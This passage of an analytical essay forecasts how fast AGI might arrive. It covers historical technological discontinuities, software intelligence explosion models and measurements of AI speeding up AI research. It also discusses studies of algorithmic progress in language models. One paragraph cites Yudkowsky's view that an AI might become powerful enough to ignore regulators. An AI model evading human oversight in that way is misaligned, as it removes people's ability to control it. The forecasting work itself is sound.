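| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
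| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these record-breakers were not very useful. Katja Grace notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Surveyed trends in a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten or more years' progress, while the other trends averaged 0.7. This favors gradual progress toward AGI, because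 AGI requires good overall performance.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate before the *Great Eastern*. If ships in general were following the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend, rather than about 400.

Grace puts the average chance of a large, robust jump at about 0.1% per trend per year, which would make one in AI before 2030 very unlikely. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. The 14% figure is a better guide for AI, because the yearly average includes thousands of years in which hardly anything happened. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate from a separate survey. It counts "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumes that a third of them would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard,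 which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. Even this may be too high.

AI Impacts studied two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in either. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend.

But if AGI is five years away on the present trend, a five-year jump would bring it at once, and AI Impacts would have considered that jump too small to count. Its threshold of 100 years makes little sense in a field that moves as fast as AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a hundred years of progress multiplies it by 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The survey is good evidence against gigantic leaps, but much weaker evidence against the fairly small ones that would matter most in the late 2020s.

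It also suggests that faster progress may follow a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace cautions that she made this comparison quickly and that somebody should check it.

### How steady improvement can cause a jump

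The 1919 transatlantic flight is the most useful case for people who expect AGI to arrive suddenly. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But airplanes lacked the range, and they kept getting faster while engineers worked on that problem. By the time one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped in 1919, even though airplanes had been getting steadily faster for sixteen years.

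AI could cross a threshold of this kind in reliability. It already works much faster than people, but checking its work uses up part of the time saved. Once an AI can finish long projects unsupervised, people will suddenly get the full benefit of its speed. AI Impacts replies that people usually combine a new machine's strengths with their own before it replaces them, as drivers did with computer navigation. It concedes that speed is different, because a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that drives badly. Jobs also vary in how much reliability they need, so AI would probably cross the threshold in one occupation after another. That would spread out the effect on the economy, though a jump in AI research alone might matter a great deal.

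AI Impacts replies more generally that crossing a threshold can make performance jump without making value for money jump. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets go just over 500 meters per second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the better gun will also cost far more.

This only works if manufacturers know where the threshold is. Grace writes that by the time people understood nuclear weapons were possible, it was already well worth building them on a huge scale. The undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes believes in would be similar, because investors can't bid up the cost of an idea nobody has had.

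AI Impacts also doubts that an algorithm's simplicity alone would cause a jump, because people have invented many simple things and jumps have remained rare. It doesn't think the ease of copying software would cause one either. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers, but the new player replaces one that was nearly as good. Copying would greatly magnify a jump with another cause.

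### Reasoning models as a test

Reasoning models were one of the largest recent advances in LLMs, and the idea behind them developed over more than two years. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a long chain of steps before answering. Researchers had known since 2022 that LLMs often do better when asked to write out their steps. OpenAI had a prototype reasoning model by November 2023 and released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

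As with ships and guns, reasoning models improved suddenly in one particular feature, so their results look sudden or smooth depending on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its previous leading model, solved an average of 12% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, while o1 solved 74%. METR's measure of the length of programming and research tasks that a model can complete half the time shows no such leap. The preview version of o1 managed tasks of about 20 minutes, and a non-reasoning Claude model from the following month did slightly better. Progress on broad measures sped up after reasoning models appeared, but the first of them stayed close to the existing trend.

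The way laboratories work makes progress more gradual. A full-sized training run is too expensive for testing an unproven idea, so researchers first try it on small models. The early version usually helps a little, and they improve it over the following months. They then put it into a flagship model along with dozens of other changes, and no single change accounts for most of the gain.

But laboratories do their largest training runs only occasionally, so steady progress looks more sudden from outside. If better methods triple efficiency each year, a company that trains a new flagship model every month gains about 10% with each release. A company that waits 18 months gains a factor of 3¹·⁵, or about 5.2, in a single release.

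Small tests can also miss a real leap, as they might with a scale-dependent algorithm or Gwern's proposed training method. The first large run would then surprise even the laboratory. Reasoning models are good evidence that even important improvements within the current paradigm arrive fairly smoothly. But they are LLMs with additional training, so they provide little evidence about such leaps, and Byrnes can reasonably say that he was predicting a different kind of advance.

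### New paradigms and the old trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander argues that even a change of paradigm would probably leave the overall trend intact. He is replying to people who think AGI must be far off because LLMs can't reach it. He says companies have little reason to risk a new approach while extra computing still improves the old one. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the alternatives they already know about, after which one works and progress continues from where it left off. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the present trend, whether or not LLMs can reach AGI.

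He doesn't think the new paradigm has to be wholly new, either. AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Even LeCun, who rejects LLMs, expects to stay within deep learning. (By Alexander's rough reckoning, an advance as big as the LLM has a 25% chance of coming within three years.)

One of his own points counts against a smooth transition. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the next paradigm won't need this time because the data centers already exist. But those years also produced a series of weaker models that everyone could learn from. If a laboratory could run a new algorithm on a hundred thousand chips within months of inventing it, the weaker-model stage might last only a few weeks. Progress would continue from where it left off only if the new method started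 out about as good as the old one and improved at a similar rate.

Earlier changes give some support to both sides. The transformer brought little or no sudden improvement in how well the best models predicted text, though progress may have sped up afterward. Machine translation changed more abruptly. From 2014, neural networks quickly surpassed the complicated hand-designed systems and replaced them. Translation research was much smaller then than the AI industry is now, so Christiano could explain this change the way he explained AlphaGo.

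### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

AI's abilities could also jump while the rest of society changes more slowly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people and organizations will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will, and announces a research organization to study these bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

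Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence would remove every bottleneck. They attribute this belief to many heads of AI companies, some of whom predict a century of progress in a few years. If the three researchers are right, there would still be time after a laboratory breakthrough to reform institutions and prepare for harm.

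Yudkowsky agrees with proponents of gradual progress about the bottlenecks, but he thinks the bottlenecks make a sudden catastrophe more likely to come without warning. In 2021 he said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference while approval took so long. He expected regulation to keep fairly capable AI from changing the economy much until an AI was powerful enough to ignore regulators.

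If institutions are slow to adopt AI, the world may never have the four-year doubling that Christiano expected as a warning, even if the technology itself improves smoothly. Slow adoption also protects people less when an AI's main job is to improve AI. A laboratory can use a new system for its own research the same day, whereas a hospital must first retrain its staff and satisfy regulators.

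## The case for a burst of advances made by AI researchers

Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. Between them, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If AI systems took over that work, a laboratory might make several years of ordinary improvements in a few months and reach AGI without any single decisive idea. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks such a burst of advances could conceivably reach pretraining as soon as 2027.

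William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI did as much research as people do, AI's research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Lower running costs would account for a factor of 10 and additional chips for a factor of 2.5. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

A larger workforce makes research faster, but a software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating with roughly the same chips. Each improvement must speed up AI researchers enough that they find the next one sooner, even though improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

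### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Economists describe this contest with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Doubling the research quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises it by only about 41% if r is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory whose stock of chips is fixed. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But by the definition of r, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double again. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, and twice as many researchers do the work:

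time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress is steadily exponential. If r is higher, the doublings come faster and faster, and if it is lower they slow down. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes one month:

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
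|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 24.6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times form a shrinking series, 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 and so on, which adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 9.2 months. The formula therefore implies infinitely many doublings in that time. That is impossible, so progress would accelerate until something the formula leaves out limited it. At r = 0.8, the series has no finite sum, and progress keeps slowing but never stops.

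Advances can come in a burst even without an explosion. At r = 0.8, a thousandfold gain in efficiency still takes only about two years. The same gain would take more than six years at an assumed normal rate of tripling each year.

The derivation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that AI does all the research, so research never waits for a human decision, and that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, although in practice some would duplicate each other's work. It also assumes that the researchers never run short of chips for experiments, and that the laboratory can use each improvement immediately instead of spending months training a new model. Finally, it assumes that r stays constant, although r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow.

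### How large and how fast

Much of the work on this question comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past progress in AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modeled the process and estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They defined a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from chips and software combined, so software alone would have to match that gain.

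Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, so the burst soon fades. At the high end, each takes 0.6 times as long, so progress accelerates.

The range is wide because r is hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency triples in a year while research input grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 1.2. But nobody has a good measure of research input. The number of papers published in a field leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and a laboratory's staff and computing budget leave out what it learns from universities and competitors. A 20% error in either growth rate could move r across the threshold.

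Recent work in economics also accounts for improvements in chips and the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models several kinds of research that help one another. For example, better chips lead to better algorithms, which in turn help design chips. In the model, higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years.

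An earlier draft, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), explains how such a small amount of automation elsewhere could matter. In its model, growth becomes explosive when

f_Y + f_S ÷ β_S + f_H ÷ β_H + f_A ÷ (α × β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI can do in producing goods (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or other research (A). Each β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and α is labor's share of the economy's output. The draft sets β at about 1 for software, which corresponds to r = 1, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research. Fully automating software research therefore contributes 1, which is the threshold. With α at 0.6, automating 5% of tasks in the other three areas adds 0.05 for production, 0.25 for chip research and about 0.03 for other research, for a total of 1.33. Most of the increase comes from chip research, because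 the draft assumes that new ideas in chip design get harder to find unusually slowly.

This scenario relies on more and better chips, so strictly speaking it would not be a software intelligence explosion. It would give governments years to respond, rather than the months in Forethought's faster cases. The draft assumes that rapid progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. The published paper says bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads fast enough, but much of the skeptics' doubt is about whether it will.

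### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If the number of researchers doubled while the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, many would have to wait to test their ideas.

Laboratories spend more on computing than on staff, so suppose computing counts for two-thirds of research output and labor for one-third. Doubling labor then raises output by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). At r = 1.2, each doubling of software would take 2^(1/1.2 − 1/3), or 1.41, times as long as the one before. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3. Some economists think computing limits progress even more than this, because labor and computing are each useless without the other.

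Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, the same chips can test twice as many models of that quality. If the computing needed for every experiment fell in this way, the number of experiments researchers could run would grow as fast as the workforce, and the threshold would return to r = 1. This argument holds for small tests, but not for ideas that researchers can judge only in a training run close to the size of the largest ones.

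In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to estimate whether research labor can replace computing. When they considered each laboratory's total research computing, they found that labor could readily replace it. When they also accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they found that labor could hardly replace it at all. The answer depends on how large useful experiments have to be, and the history of four companies is evidently too short to settle it.

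Training a leading model from scratch also takes months, so a laboratory could not train ten generations of models that way in half a year. It could keep improving an existing model, or use efficiency gains to shorten the next run. A method that needs half the computing can produce an equally good model in about half the time on the same chips. But the laboratory can't also use that gain to make the model better, so progress would be slower than the simple formula implies.

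### Data from a slow world

Software improvements often come from better training data, such as cleaner text, harder problems with checkable answers, and records of experts at work. AI companies buy much of this data from people, and adding AI researchers to a laboratory won't make those people write faster.

AI can produce its own data when a program can check the results, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. It can also write new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, along with the programs that grade them. But it takes years to find out whether someone has managed a company well, and no amount of research effort will shorten that wait much. Simulations help only if they are accurate, which somebody has to check against real companies.

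A shortage of real-world data might therefore affect what kind of AI the burst produced more than whether it happened. AI research has plenty of measurable goals, such as lower loss or faster training. A laboratory could end up with systems that were superhuman at mathematics, programming and AI research but still couldn't run the shop in San Francisco. These systems would not be AGI, although they might soon find a way to build it.

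Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, both researchers at METR, wrote a paper on this feedback with seven other economists. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing and experiments, and the possibility that AI might improve mainly at research and development. The two researchers found none of the evidence overwhelming and wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

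### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Scale-dependent algorithms, which help more in larger training runs, are a subtler problem because they could make past estimates of r too high. Much of the measured progress in pretraining may come from such algorithms, in which case it is partly due to training runs getting larger. Training runs can't grow much in a software intelligence explosion.

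Davidson (2026) illustrates the error with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his example, mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network, reduces the computing needed for training by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that discovers the design while its runs are small, and measures the benefit after they have grown a thousandfold, will credit the whole gain to the algorithm, even though the gain would have been much smaller without the growth in computing.

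He thinks AI companies probably make only a mild version of this mistake, because they measure progress every few months. In his example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It then estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, and calculates the gain in efficiency as

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should train the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and ask what the 2025 algorithms would need to match that smaller model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain is

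2.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5

Davidson concludes that the correction is small and probably not a serious obstacle to an explosion. But a small correction matters if r is close to 1. Since r depends on the growth rate, the corrected value is about three-quarters of the original (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3). An estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, which is below the threshold. His numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about the true value of r. But the correction can't be assumed harmless until somebody has done the calculation with real figures, which Davidson wants AI companies to publish.

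His correction also holds computing constant for only one year at a time. The next comparison starts from a larger run, which may have helped researchers find algorithms they would have missed at the old scale. In an explosion, researchers would have to find many years' worth of improvements at nearly the same scale, and they might run out.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that scale dependence could instead favor a burst. If each increase in scale makes new algorithms possible, AI researchers that start with much larger data centers than today's might have far more to discover. Past progress would then be poor evidence either for or against a burst.

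### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of its own work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. But Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a post listed in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive.

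In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge this kind of effect on their own work.

Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

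Anthropic also asked a group of AI agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A burst of advances like this one could look more impressive in small experiments than in the models people use.

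Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had gone off course, then asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. The improvement over five months is notable, but the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

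METR found more modest results in July 2026, when it tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already improved the program many times, so the remaining gains were hard to find. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of labor on each further 1% improvement. The best agents improved the program further, but they were better value than people only on budgets of up to about $3,000. On larger budgets, they ran out of useful ideas sooner than people did. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which fits the argument that chips will limit progress, though METR thinks its setup was wasteful.

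NanoGPT is tiny, and METR tested agents working without people. The best evidence about a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

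The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

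AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers had developed. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but it tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by only about 20%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

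Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. OpenAI has reported "early signs" of AI improving itself (*RSI Is the New AGI*), but no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of OpenAI.

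The pace of progress could double whether or not r is above 1. AI could speed up research once and then run into harder problems, and Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing while METR measured the company's progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) therefore separates the feedback into three links: AI has to provide more research labor as it improves, the extra labor has to produce more research without a matching increase in chips, and that research has to improve AI.

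He thinks the link from better AI to more labor is much stronger than he had believed. The link from labor to research also looks stronger, because progress sped up when the growth of labor did, even though the growth of computing did not. That rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which more labor adds nothing without more computing, but chips could still become a bottleneck at five or ten times the old pace. He raised his estimate of the link from research back to better AI only slightly.

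Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same assessment as a sign that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without people, if the trend continues. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but he thinks whether progress then accelerates "could go either way". Davidson's view is easier to defend, since METR measured a single change of pace, whereas r describes how the pace keeps changing. Even if progress doesn't accelerate after full automation, he expects it to be two to three times faster than before.

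## What the record of algorithmic progress shows

The three views imply different histories. If a few large ideas produced most of the past gains, another large idea could plausibly produce the next gains. If the gains came from thousands of small improvements, progress is more likely to stay gradual, or to speed up once AI systems can search for such improvements themselves. Either way, some of the gains may have depended on growing compute, which a small team can't afford and a software intelligence explosion would not have.

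### What 231 language models imply

The best-known estimate of the rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared the size, amount of training data and loss (error in predicting standard texts) of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly growth of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives this range, rounded to 2–6 times a year.

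To separate better methods from larger models, they used a formula in which loss falls with a model's size, with its data and with the calendar:

loss = (A ÷ N^a) × e^(−g × t) + (B ÷ D^b) × e^(−h × t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The exponents a and b describe how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow, and g and h describe how quickly it falls with time alone. Comparing models of different sizes from the same period gives a and b, while comparing models of similar size from different years gives g and h. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(g/a) and the data by e^(h/b). Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the yearly gain in efficiency is the product of those two factors.

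The method measures algorithmic progress indirectly, as the improvement over time that model size and the amount of training data don't explain. If developers switched to cleaner text, for example, the resulting improvement would count as algorithmic progress, because the formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality.

The method also cannot easily separate the effect of time from the effect of scale, because models grew as methods improved. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best together gave a halving time between 1.5 and 17.6 months. When they left out the transformers, too few models remained to rule out zero progress. Parker Whitfill has since argued that the correlation between compute and measured efficiency may have inflated the estimate of the total gain about tenfold.

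Compounding the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues warn that no two models in their data differ by even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute and data.

Epoch AI's study estimated that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain in compute efficiency, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The group equates this to almost two years of ordinary progress. On these figures, even the most important idea of the decade was a modest jump. But the study's formula left little room for the transformer's advantage to vary with scale. The estimated gain was 6.6-fold for a training run of 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold for one a thousand times larger.

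### The transformer's growing lead

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) checked this by training models themselves. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers swap one part of a modern system for its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the system then needs. Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

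Most parts contributed little. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the simple operation applied inside each layer) 1.17-fold. Changing how the step size shrinks during training made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it.

Multiplying the separate gains from four of the parts predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but when Gundlach and colleagues replaced all four at once, they measured only a 1.33-fold improvement. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. When developers have tuned parts to work together, removing just one makes that part look more valuable than it is. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate total progress.

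Together, the tested changes, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this tiny scale. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The explanation they propose is scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading design before the transformer) at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. If C is training compute and "excess loss" is the loss above an estimated floor set by the unpredictability of text itself, the curves are

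LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

To match the LSTM's loss, the transformer needs compute that grows only as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.72 (0.067 ÷ 0.093). Its advantage therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in that compute (10^0.28 ≈ 1.9). In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77-fold.

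The other change that helped more at larger scale was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any additional compute into a larger model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that the model and its data should grow together, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew.

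Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

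Two ideas account for 88% of the gain, and both depend on scale. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would bring a 32-fold gain in the same time.

The transformer is the best evidence in the record that a single idea can bring a large gain. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, its 77-fold gain equals about 4.4 years of progress, enough to call it an algorithmic breakthrough. Yet published models showed little sudden improvement when it appeared. One reason is that Gundlach and colleagues compared it with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so their figure includes gains that better LSTMs had already made by 2017. Another is that the rest of the advantage emerged over several years, as companies paid for larger training runs.

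The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, so by the 6 × N × D rule it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The extrapolation to 2023 reaches some 65,000 times that compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction would put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two ideas still account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the total.

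The list of large ideas may be too short, however. Forethought points to two studies in which mixture of experts produced a far larger gain in compute efficiency than the twofold gain Gundlach and colleagues assumed. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, mostly accepted the new findings, including the point about scale.

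If they are right, measured efficiency can double every eight months without researchers finding a twofold improvement every eight months. Suppose a company adopted the transformer in 2018, invented nothing afterward and trained larger models each year. Its measured efficiency would keep rising, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Scale-dependent algorithms can inflate estimates of r in this way.

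### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments can't show what better text contributed. Fogelson, a co-author, has said they don't claim that data must fill the remaining gap or that their results explain the wider growth in AI's abilities.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge had already argued that data explains much of what is called algorithmic progress. He was fairly sure of this from experience but offered little detailed evidence. He proposed that forecasters treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate causes instead of calling everything but compute "algorithmic."

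In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers chose an openly published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in text raised efficiency 12.0-fold, while improvements in recipes over the same period raised it only 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model. Together, the newest recipe and the newest text raised efficiency by about 1.57-fold a year. The combined gain over six years was 15-fold, well short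 of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

The experimenters cautioned against concluding that work on models had hardly mattered. They thought its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. When developers enlarge a model and spread it over more chips, memory runs out, and the adjustments to its parameters can suddenly become enormous and ruin the run. Methods that prevent these problems save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the problems barely arise. Millidge argues similarly in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that if scaling were as simple as making a small model somewhat bigger, which anyone can do, the field would have discovered it much sooner.

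Selecting text carefully probably matters less for large models too. A small model has little room for what it learns, so junk in its training data does more harm. Forethought cites work in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. The choice of tests also affected the result. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and medical papers, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the tests mostly used ordinary English prose.

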